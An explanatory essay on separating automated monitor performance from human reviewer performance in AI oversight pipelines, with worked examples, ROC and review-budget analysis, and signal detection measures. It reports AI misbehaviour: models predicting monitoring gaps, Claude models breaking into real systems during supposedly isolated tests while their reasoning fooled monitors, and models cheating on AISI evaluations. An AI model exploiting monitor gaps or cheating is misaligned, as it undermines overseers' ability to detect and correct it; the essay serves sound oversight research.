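# Separating monitor performance from human reviewer performance in AI oversight pipelines

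## How a monitor and a human reviewer produce one decision

AI systems run at scale produce far more activity than people can read, so many organisations split oversight between an automated monitor and a human reviewer. The monitor, usually another AI model, reads the system's outputs or actions and flags the suspicious ones. The reviewer then reads the flagged cases and decides which are harmful. The pipeline is the whole sequence, from the activity the monitor reads to the action that follows the reviewer's decision.

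A pipeline gives one result for each case, which is whether anyone acted on it. If it catches 60% of harmful cases, that figure doesn't show how many of the other 40% the monitor missed and how many it flagged but a reviewer dismissed. An organisation needs to know this to improve the pipeline, because replacing the monitor won't stop a careless reviewer from dismissing harmful cases.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. Its framework separates a task layer (the AI system, its users and the job they do) from an oversight layer (the overseers, their tools and their organisation). The monitor is a tool in the oversight layer, even when it is an AI model.

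### From activity to action

The most detailed public examples come from AI companies that monitor their own agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks such as programming. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the common pattern. A monitor reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity. People then examine the flags, judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. Because the monitoring is offline, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted, people can undo damage but not prevent it.

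*Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026) describes the pipeline used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Two monitors screened traffic first. One received only the agent's output, including its written reasoning. It covered all such output from the most common agent set-ups, but only 5% of other reasoning output that showed signs of tool use. The other monitor also received the prompts. It covered a quarter of the exchanges in which common agent set-ups took actions, small fractions of the remaining traffic, and everything the output-only monitor flagged. Each monitor flagged roughly 1% of the traffic it covered.

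Before anyone reviewed those flags, a second automated stage filtered out common kinds of false positive, discarding 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor had flagged, and summarised the rest. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's run) a week. They reported any strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack, and staff decided how much to investigate it. Responses could range from reversing the agent's actions to changing how the company trains later models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) adds that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

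OpenAI's pipeline has the same structure as Anthropic's. Marcus Williams of OpenAI wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* (2026) that the system monitors 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that higher-severity cases go to a person within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert in ten thousand trajectories, compared with Anthropic's one flag in a hundred. The difference is weak evidence of which monitor is better, because OpenAI's figure counts alerts of only one severity grade, while Anthropic's counts every flag before filtering.

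### Who sees which cases

In these company pipelines, reviewers see only the transcripts that the monitor flags. The pipeline therefore cannot catch more harmful transcripts than the monitor flags, however good the reviewers are.

In other pipelines, the monitor's output is advisory, and the reviewer sees every case along with its flag or score. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that checks head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability, while clinicians interpret the images. A radiologist who reads every scan can still find a bleed that the software missed. However, this arrangement takes a lot of reading time and exposes the radiologist to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, more than the evidence warrants.

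The monitor and the reviewer can also classify the same cases without access to each other's verdicts, and a fixed rule then combines the two verdicts. An "and" rule counts a case as harmful only when both classify it as harmful, while an "or" rule counts it as harmful when either does. The "and" rule produces fewer false accusations and more misses than the "or" rule.

### A worked example and the basic measures

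Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and a gatekeeping monitor reads all 100,000. It flags 80 of the harmful transcripts and 999 of the harmless ones. A reviewer reads all 1,079 flagged transcripts and confirms the flag on 60 of the 80 harmful ones and about 50 of the 999 harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
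| Monitor flags | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Reviewer confirms | 60 | about 50 | about 55% |

Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines, here 100%. Prevalence is the share of cases that are harmful, here 0.1%. The hit rate, which other fields call sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful cases that a component identifies. The monitor's hit rate is 80%, the reviewer's is 75% on the flagged cases, and the pipeline's is 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a component wrongly identifies as harmful. It is 1% for the monitor, about 5% for the reviewer on the flagged cases, and 0.05% for the whole pipeline.

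Precision is the share of flagged or confirmed cases that are actually harmful. In the example, it is 7.4% for the monitor's flags and about 55% for the reviewer's confirmations. More than nine in ten of the monitor's flags are false despite its 1% false-alarm rate, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

Precision therefore changes with prevalence even when the monitor stays the same. If 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts were harmful, a monitor with the same hit and false-alarm rates would flag 800 harmful and 990 harmless transcripts, and its precision would be 45%. The reviewer's precision also depends on the monitor, because flagged transcripts are 74 times as likely to be harmful as transcripts overall. If the same reviewer read all of the original 100,000 transcripts and still confirmed 75% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the confirmed cases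 would comprise 75 harmful transcripts and about 5,000 harmless ones, a precision of 1.5%.

With the same figures, if the monitor and this reviewer each judged every transcript and their errors were unrelated, the "and" rule would catch 60% of harmful cases and the "or" rule would catch 95%. But the "or" rule would also wrongly flag about 5,900 harmless transcripts, and either rule would require a person to read all 100,000.

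### The chain rule

Where the monitor is a gatekeeper, the share of harmful cases that the pipeline catches is a product of four terms:

share caught = coverage × share flagged × share of those reaching a person × share of those confirmed

Each term counts only harmful cases, and each term after the first is a share of the cases that passed the previous step. The share flagged is out of the cases the monitor examined, the share reaching a person is out of the cases it flagged, and the share confirmed is out of the cases a person read. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.60.

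GovAI asks companies to publish almost the same quantities: the fraction of outputs they monitor, the fraction of constructed attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review (one number that combines flagging and filtering), and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.

Companies report coverage as the share of all activity that they monitor, but the formula requires the share of *harmful* activity that is monitored. The two shares are equal if harmful activity is as common in monitored activity as in unmonitored activity. OpenAI's unmonitored activity comes mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, which are unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic conceded that an AI system with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these gaps, so it treated them as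 roughly a fixed reduction in the monitor's hit rate. This treatment depends on a judgement about the model's behaviour that the coverage percentage alone cannot support.

The term for reaching a person can be much smaller than 1, but it is easy to forget because it equals 1 in a simple pipeline. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need more than 21 weeks for the 1,079 flags in the example. A filter that discarded 95% of them would leave about 54, roughly a week's work. Since 80 of the flagged transcripts are harmful, even a perfect filter would have to drop 26 harmful ones. If a reviewer then confirmed 75% of the rest, the pipeline's hit rate would fall to about 40%, even though neither the monitor nor the reviewer had become worse.

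A fifth term could cover what happens after confirmation, because confirming a case helps only if somebody acts on it. There is little evidence on this term. Anthropic stated that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or find effective remedies.

### Why the reviewer's hit rate depends on the monitor

The reviewer in the example recognised 75% of the harmful transcripts in the queue, but might recognise a smaller share if shown all the harmful transcripts. The 20 that the monitor missed may well be the subtle ones, which a person may also miss for the same reasons.

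The example gives only a range for the reviewer's hit rate on all harmful transcripts. Assume that the reviewer would judge the 80 flagged transcripts the same way without the flag. The hit rate is then 60% if the reviewer would recognise none of the other 20, and 80% if the reviewer would recognise all of them. Suppose the reviewer would recognise 5, which makes the rate 65%. Multiplying the monitor's 80% by this 65% gives 52%, but the pipeline catches 60%. The product is too low because the 65% covers all harmful transcripts, while the pipeline's result depends on the reviewer's hit rate on the flagged ones. Multiplying would be correct only if the reviewer did equally well on flagged and unflagged harmful transcripts.

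When the monitor is an adviser and the reviewer sees everything, the unflagged cases come back into the sum:

share caught = (share flagged × share confirmed among flagged) + (share unflagged × share confirmed among unflagged)

With the same figures, this gives 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65, again assuming that seeing a flag, or seeing none, does not change the reviewer's judgement.

### The same result from opposite weaknesses

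Two pipelines with full coverage and no filter can both catch 54% of harmful cases even if their monitors and reviewers perform differently. In one, the monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and the reviewer confirms 60% of those. In the other, the monitor flags 60% and the reviewer confirms 90% of those.

In the pipeline with the strong monitor, the monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful cases and the reviewer fails to confirm another 36. A perfect monitor would raise the number caught only from 54 to 60, while a reviewer who confirmed 90% of the flagged harmful cases would raise it to 81. That organisation should look at its reviewers' training, the time they have and the evidence they see. In the pipeline with the strong reviewer, the monitor misses 40 cases and the reviewer fails to confirm 6. A perfect reviewer would raise the number caught to 60, and a monitor that flagged 90% of harmful cases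 would raise it to 81. This organisation needs a better monitor, or a lower threshold for flagging and enough people to review the longer queue.

### Two older accounts of the problem

People worked behind automated monitors long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who want to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the tasks they cannot automate, including checking that the automation works.

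Bainbridge doubted that people can monitor an automatic system effectively. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators will not closely watch a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a computer has the job because human judgement is not adequate to it, the person who must decide whether to accept the computer's decision has what Bainbridge called an "impossible" task.

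Part of this applies to transcripts. Few people could stay alert while reading 100,000 transcripts to find the 100 harmful ones, which is the reason to use a gatekeeper. The 20 harmful transcripts it doesn't flag are equivalent to Bainbridge's failed alarm. But Bainbridge was writing about operators who must act while a process runs, and noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An offline reviewer has at least that advantage if the queue is short.

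Bainbridge described the difficulty but offered no way to measure it, and signal detection theory provides one. The theory divides the world into signal and noise, usually treats the observer's answer as a yes or a no, and measures separately how well the observer distinguishes signal from noise and how readily the observer answers yes. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory applies to a person, a machine or both together. All three can therefore be measured on a common scale. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, traces work on joint detection back to Pollack and Madans in 1964.

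Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an alarm as a single detection system. The two observe partially correlated noisy channels, so their evidence overlaps, as do some of their errors. The more their evidence overlaps, the less a second look adds. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to get the best detection and false-alarm rates from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacts with the threshold. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

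In the running example, lowering the monitor's threshold might raise the number of harmful transcripts it flags from 80 to 90 and triple the false flags to 2,997. The monitor's hit rate improves, but the reviewer now has 3,087 transcripts to read. If the reviewer hurries and confirms only 60% of the 90 harmful ones, the pipeline catches 54, down from 60.

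## Measuring the monitor at the number of flags people can review

A monitor usually gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold set by the organisation. A hit rate of 80% therefore describes the monitor at only one threshold. In the example above, the same monitor with a lower threshold flagged 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts, but also 2,997 harmless ones. Evaluators therefore need to set the threshold before they measure the monitor, and in a pipeline with human review, that threshold depends on how many flags people can read.

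### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. At a very high threshold the monitor flags nothing, and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the monitor flags everything and both reach 100%. The two results so far in the running example, a hit rate of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and a hit rate of 90% at 3%, are points on one curve. Random scores would produce a straight diagonal line, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply at the left edge.

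Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but an oversight team can handle only very low rates. With 99,900 harmless transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 9,990 false flags. A team that can read 300 transcripts needs a rate of about 0.3% or less, which covers only 0.3% of the graph's width.

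The area can be badly misleading, as two invented monitors show. Monitor A gives its highest scores to 500 harmless transcripts and ranks all 100 harmful ones directly below them, for an area of 0.995. Monitor B ranks 60 harmful transcripts above everything else and scores the rest at random, for an area of 0.80. A team that reads the 300 highest-scoring transcripts gets no harmful ones from Monitor A and 60 from Monitor B. A team that reads 600 gets all 100 from Monitor A and still only about 60 from Monitor B.

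In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared classifiers that screen prompts for requests about biological weapons. They considered the ordinary area under the ROC curve unreliable at low false-alarm rates, and the hit rate at any single false-alarm rate too noisy. So they computed the area with false-alarm rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

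In a test set of 1,000 harmless transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% corresponds to two or three transcripts, so a couple of unusual ones determine the threshold. The logarithmic area smooths out this noise and suits comparisons of research designs. But half of it comes from false-alarm rates above 1%, which are too high for a team that can review only 300 flags. A team that knows how many flags it can review needs the hit rate at that number, and enough harmless test cases to estimate it.

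Another way to summarise the curve is average precision, which averages the precision of the flags as the threshold falls and the hit rate rises. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) uses it because it is more informative than accuracy or an ROC curve when the aim is to find rare cases. Only 0.129% of the paper's 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions were fraudulent, so a system that called every one of them legitimate would be 99.87% accurate. Unlike the ROC area, average precision drops sharply when many of the highest-ranked cases are false flags. However, it still averages over many thresholds, including some that would produce more flags than people could review.

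### The budget condition

The review budget determines the threshold through one equation:

(harmful cases × hit rate) + (harmless cases × false-alarm rate) = review budget

The two terms on the left are the flags from harmful cases and the flags from harmless cases. Both grow as the threshold falls, so, apart from ties between scores, only one threshold uses the budget exactly. The *hit rate at the budget* is the monitor's hit rate at that threshold. In the example, 100 × 0.80 = 80 flags from harmful cases and 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 flags from harmless cases fill a budget of 1,079 reviews, so the hit rate at the budget is 0.80.

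On the ROC graph, the equation is a straight line that falls steeply from left to right. For a budget of 300, the line is hit rate = 3 − 999 × false-alarm rate. The monitor operates where this line crosses the monitor's ROC curve.

The hit rate at a budget depends on the workload as well as the monitor. If 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts were harmful, even a perfect monitor could send reviewers only 300 of them, so its hit rate at the budget would be 30%. Comparing two monitors is therefore fair only if both are tested with the same volume of traffic, the same prevalence and the same budget.

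The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues used a harmless test set that included harmful-looking prompts, and they expected false-alarm rates on it to be much higher than on typical use. A team that chose its threshold using such a test set would send its reviewers fewer flags than they could read and miss harmful cases it had the capacity to catch.

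A team that reviews offline can rank a week's transcripts and read from the top, so it doesn't have to set a numerical threshold in advance. A monitor that must flag activity as it happens does need one, and a threshold chosen for one version of a monitor may not work for another. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister by policy topic, then calculated how many outputs would go to a person if every output with a confidence score below 0.99 did.

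The configurations were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of outputs sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, or from about 11 outputs to about 490. Some of this spread may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since in some configurations the score could come from a point before the model's final answer. In practice too, a small change to the prompt or output format can multiply the reviewers' workload without changing accuracy much, so a team should recount the flags whenever it changes the monitor.

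### When the budget shrinks

Suppose the budget in the running example falls from 1,079 reviews to 300. The organisation raises the threshold until the monitor flags 60 harmful and 240 harmless transcripts. The reviewer still confirms 75% of the harmful transcripts in the queue.

| Review budget | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Monitor's hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
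| 1,079 | 80 | 999 | 80% | 1% | 60 |
| 300 | 60 | 240 | 60% | 0.24% | 45 |

The pipeline now catches 45 harmful transcripts, down from 60. The monitor gives every transcript the same score as before, so its ROC curve is unchanged and it separates harmful from harmless transcripts equally well. The reviewer's skill has not changed either, so the loss of 15 catches is due to review capacity.

A manager can check whether the monitor has got worse by holding the review budget fixed. A manager who saw only the hit rate fall from 80% to 60% might conclude that it had, and pay for a new one. If the monitor flagged 50 harmful and 250 harmless transcripts in the next comparable batch, again with 300 reviews, its discrimination on that batch would be worse, and the pipeline would miss another seven or eight harmful transcripts.

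By the same figures, the 779 reviews that the team gave up would have covered 20 harmful transcripts and 759 harmless ones, and the reviewer would have confirmed 15 of the harmful ones. That is one confirmed harmful transcript for every 52 reviews, compared with one for every seven in the 300 reviews that remain. Whether it is worth adding capacity for the extra reviews depends on how much harm a missed case does.

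The team could instead have kept the old threshold and read 300 of the 1,079 flags at random. It would then have read about 22 harmful transcripts and caught about 17, far fewer than 45, because random selection ignores the monitor's ranking. In the chain rule, reading flags at random lowers the share of flagged cases that reach a person, while raising the threshold lowers the share flagged. A low value for either share may therefore result from a shortage of reviewers.

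Anthropic faced a shortage like this in spring 2026 while checking the environments it uses to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. An automated review flagged environments with suspected defects, such as ways for a model to cheat, and a person had to judge each flag. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and defects were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using in production.

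### Counting an audited case as caught

Control evaluations test whether oversight would hold up if an AI model were working against it. They allot a fixed number of human audits and often count a harmful case as caught if it is audited. Counted this way, the pipeline with 300 reviews catches 60% of harmful cases. That figure falls to 45% when we include the reviewer's measured hit rate of 75%, and it would fall to 30% if the reviewer recognised half of the harmful cases they reviewed.

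The reviewer's errors are worth including in the evaluation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when people must approve each command before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs it, they click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. An auditor with a limited number of transcripts and plenty of time may do better than a programmer in a hurry, but an evaluation that assumes a perfect auditor can't show how much better.

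If reviewers recognise the same share of harmful cases from every monitor, including their errors lowers each monitor's result in proportion and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change if monitors find different kinds of cases. Suppose one monitor puts 60 harmful transcripts in the audit, most of them subtle, and reviewers recognise 60% of them. Another puts in 50 blatant ones, and reviewers recognise 90%. The first monitor puts more harmful cases in the audit, but reviewers catch only 36 of them, compared with 45 from the second. The reviewers' hit rate therefore has to be measured separately for each monitor, on the cases it selects.

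### Filters between the monitor and the reviewer

So far a flag has meant that a person will read the transcript, but in many pipelines it means only that another model will. Anthropic, for example, screens conversations with its public models using a classifier that needs little compute. This classifier reads every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a second classifier, which is more accurate but needs more compute. The first classifier can flag far too many exchanges because checking them takes computing time but no human attention.

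Adding a second stage can change a monitor's error rate a lot. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a two-stage automated check, a fast filter followed by a slower classifier. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real agent actions, the fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%.

The slower classifier also threw out some correct flags. On 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic cases in which an agent sent data where it should not go, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% figure is based on about nine missed cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The blog mbgsec (2026), which reproduced these results, agreed with Anthropic's decision to prioritize avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses, but added that it gives security teams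 no new guarantees.

Whether the second stage helps depends on how many flags people can review. Suppose a pipeline with these error rates, with miss rates taken from the 52 real cases, screened 100,000 actions, of which 100 were harmful. The fast filter alone would flag about 8,585 actions, 93 of them harmful. Both stages together would flag about 483, 83 of them harmful, so adding the second stage would lose ten harmful actions. But a team that read 300 randomly chosen flags would see about three harmful actions with the fast filter alone and about 52 with both stages. The team would see more harmful actions without the second stage only if it could read more than about 7,650 of the fast filter's 8,585 flags.

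A second stage can improve accuracy as well as save time. Cunningham and colleagues found that running a low-compute classifier before their strongest one sometimes did slightly better than the strongest one alone. They attributed this to the two classifiers making different errors, so that the first removed many more of the second's false positives than its true positives. The result holds for a fixed test set. It also depends on setting a low threshold for the first classifier, because the second can't recover anything the first discards.

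"The monitor's hit rate" is ambiguous in a pipeline with several automated stages. In the auto mode test on real cases, it is 93% after the fast filter and 83% after both stages. The review budget applies to the flags that reach people, so the hit rate should be measured after the last automated stage. GovAI found that this figure was missing from Anthropic's published results.

### How much reaches people in practice

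Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes automated monitoring of part of the company's internal use of its models. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second-stage filter is still in place and researchers review "on the order of 50 trajectories per week", as they did in April.

Thezvi reads the results as showing that the second stage reduces false positives about 185-fold, but also loses most of the true positives in two cases. Thezvi thought this was probably acceptable if the losses were close to random, since enough true flags would remain to reveal a problem. But if the losses followed a predictable pattern, a whole kind of misbehaviour could go undetected.

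A filter this strict would cut the 999 false flags in the running example to about five. If it also discarded half of the 80 harmful transcripts, the queue would hold 45 transcripts, less than a week's work at Anthropic's rate. The reviewer would catch 30 harmful transcripts. Without the filter, the reviewer would catch 60, but the review would take at least 21 weeks.

Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents involved a much larger reduction. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. People reading 50 a week would need about 3,500 years to finish, so Claude reviewed them instead.

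A flag from that first scan meant only that a transcript contained something like a web address, so the 9.2 million flagged transcripts were not necessarily suspicious. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence of a high hit rate. A search with a 50% hit rate would have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four, if each detection were independent.

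Sharma's fraud study shows that a rule for choosing cases can leave people with almost nothing to do. A classifier scored the transactions, and an agent built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 of the uncertain ones, half of them fraudulent. The agent looked up evidence on each one and gave a verdict with a written rationale. It was right in 39 cases, while calling a transaction fraudulent when the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right in 43.

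Sharma then tried a rule that would send a case to a person when the agent contradicted a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two of the 60 cases. The agent was wrong in both, but it had made 21 errors in total, and the rule let the other 19 through without review. No person took part in the experiment, but even a perfect reviewer would have raised the number of correct decisions only from 39 to 41, still fewer than the classifier got right alone.

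A looser rule would have helped somewhat. The agent and the classifier disagreed in eight cases, and a perfect reviewer who saw all eight would have brought the total to 45. The remaining 15 errors were cases where both were wrong, so no rule based on disagreement could have sent them to a person.

The escalation rate of 3.3% is also a poor guide to workload. Sharma devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases. Half of those cases were fraudulent, compared with about 0.18% of the roughly 103,000 test transactions with similarly uncertain scores. The rule escalated none of the 30 legitimate cases, but a sample of 30 can't rule out a true rate as high as 10%. At that rate, reviewers would receive about 10,000 legitimate transactions.

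### Why reviewers' verdicts are a poor answer key

Calculating any hit rate in this section requires knowing which cases are harmful. In a working pipeline, the easiest substitute for that knowledge is the reviewers' verdicts, which the organisation already records. But a monitor scored only against those verdicts will look better or worse than it is.

In the running example with 1,079 reviews, the reviewer confirms 110 transcripts, of which 60 are harmful and about 50 are not. The reviewer reads only transcripts that the monitor flagged, so the monitor's hit rate measured against the reviewer's verdicts is 100%, however many harmful transcripts it missed. The 20 harmful transcripts that the reviewer dismissed count as false alarms by the monitor.

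If the reviewer also reads the unflagged transcripts, the monitor's measured hit rate is no longer guaranteed to be 100%, but the reviewer's mistakes still distort it. The reviewer would recognise 5 of the 20 harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. Leaving aside harmless transcripts that the reviewer wrongly confirms, the verdicts would then list 65 harmful transcripts, of which the monitor flagged 60. Its measured hit rate would be 92%, although its true hit rate is 80%. The measured rate rises with the number of blind spots the monitor shares with the reviewer, because the 15 harmful transcripts that neither recognised are counted as harmless ones that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

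The reviewer's false confirmations push the result in the other direction. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 5% of the 98,901 unflagged harmless transcripts as harmful, they would add about 4,945 cases that the monitor hadn't flagged, and its measured hit rate would fall to about 2%. When harmful cases are this rare, even a modest rate of reviewer error can make the measured hit rate very inaccurate.

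Yorke's experiment suggests how common shared errors can be. On 191 questions, about 16% of the total, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the default configuration's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its labels had changed. All eight were versions of one model, so they probably share more errors than a monitor and a person would.

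Still, the same text can mislead both a person and a monitor. In one of the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic found that its offline monitors that read such reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning made it look as if no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's staff recognised that something serious had happened, but their first report also relied on the model's own text when describing what the model believed. Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

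Reviewers also dismiss correct flags as false positives. When Anthropic looked back at its checks on training environments, it found that this had happened in some cases and had kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. A score based on the reviewers' verdicts would have counted those correct flags as errors by the monitor. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

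A better answer key includes harmful cases that people found without relying on the monitor's flags. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used manually found cases to check a monitor that detects cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations require a model to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action that breaks those rules or goes outside the scope of the task, such as searching the internet for the solution. The monitor reads the model's full record of reasoning and actions, then labels the whole run and the individual steps.

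AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. This check can reveal cheating that the monitor failed to flag, which a review of flagged runs cannot. However, the examples contain only cheating that people could recognise, so the estimated miss rate will be too low if some kinds of cheating escape both people and the monitor.

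AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. It treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. That is reasonable as long as the monitor produces fewer false positives than it misses cheating runs, which is why the work on false positives mattered even though the aim was to find cheating.

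## Measuring the reviewer without the monitor

In the running example, the reviewer confirmed 75% of the harmful transcripts in the queue, knowing that the monitor had flagged every one of them. The 75% therefore reflects both the reviewer's judgement and the effect of the flag. To work out what the reviewer adds to the monitor, or how the flag affects the reviewer, we need to know how well the same reviewer judges the same transcripts without the monitor's help.

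To measure reviewers' baseline performance, an evaluator gives them transcripts without the monitor's flags, scores or summaries, and compares their verdicts with answers established in some other way. Reviewers who know that every transcript came from the flagged queue still know what the monitor decided, so the evaluator should mix in unflagged transcripts and tell the reviewers about the mixture. The time limit should match real work, because giving reviewers twenty minutes per transcript when they get five on the job will overstate their performance.

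The test also needs enough harmful cases. With 80, a measured hit rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 84%.

### Ability and strictness

A hit rate alone can't show how able a reviewer is, because anyone can reach 100% by calling everything harmful. The two measures from signal detection theory each combine the hit rate with the false-alarm rate. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer tells harmful cases from harmless ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer demands before calling a case harmful:

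d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(5%) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "harmless", and a negative c means the opposite. The reviewer in the example, whose rates are 75% and 5%, has a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 0.5.

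Suppose two other reviewers read the same 1,079 flagged transcripts, and each confirms 60% of the harmful ones.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful confirmed | Harmless confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| Stricter | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 | 48 | 20 |
| Less able | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 48 | 100 |

The stricter reviewer is as able as the original one and could match the original's results by confirming more doubtful cases. If the less able reviewer raised their hit rate to 75% in the same way, they would confirm about 195 harmless transcripts, up from 100. That reviewer needs training, more time or better evidence.

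These formulas assume that the evidence for harmful and harmless cases follows two normal curves of equal spread. An evaluator can check this by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each verdict, which gives several points on an ROC curve. The formulas also can't be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to replace 0% with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate, so a reviewer with no false alarms on 50 harmless cases is given a false-alarm rate of 1%.

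### People miss more when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the prevalence effect in 2005. In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later experiments found the effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards.

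In the most realistic test, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This kept the prevalence of cancer at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

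The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, although this difference could be due to chance. Together, the miss and false-alarm rates put c at about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were stricter when cancer was rare. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, but with only 50 healthy cases that gap is uncertain. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. The images also carried marks from computer-aided detection software, so neither miss rate is a strictly unaided baseline.

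Across the wider literature, low prevalence mostly changes how strict people are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence and prevalence near 50%. People's criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ showed no reliable change. The largest shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

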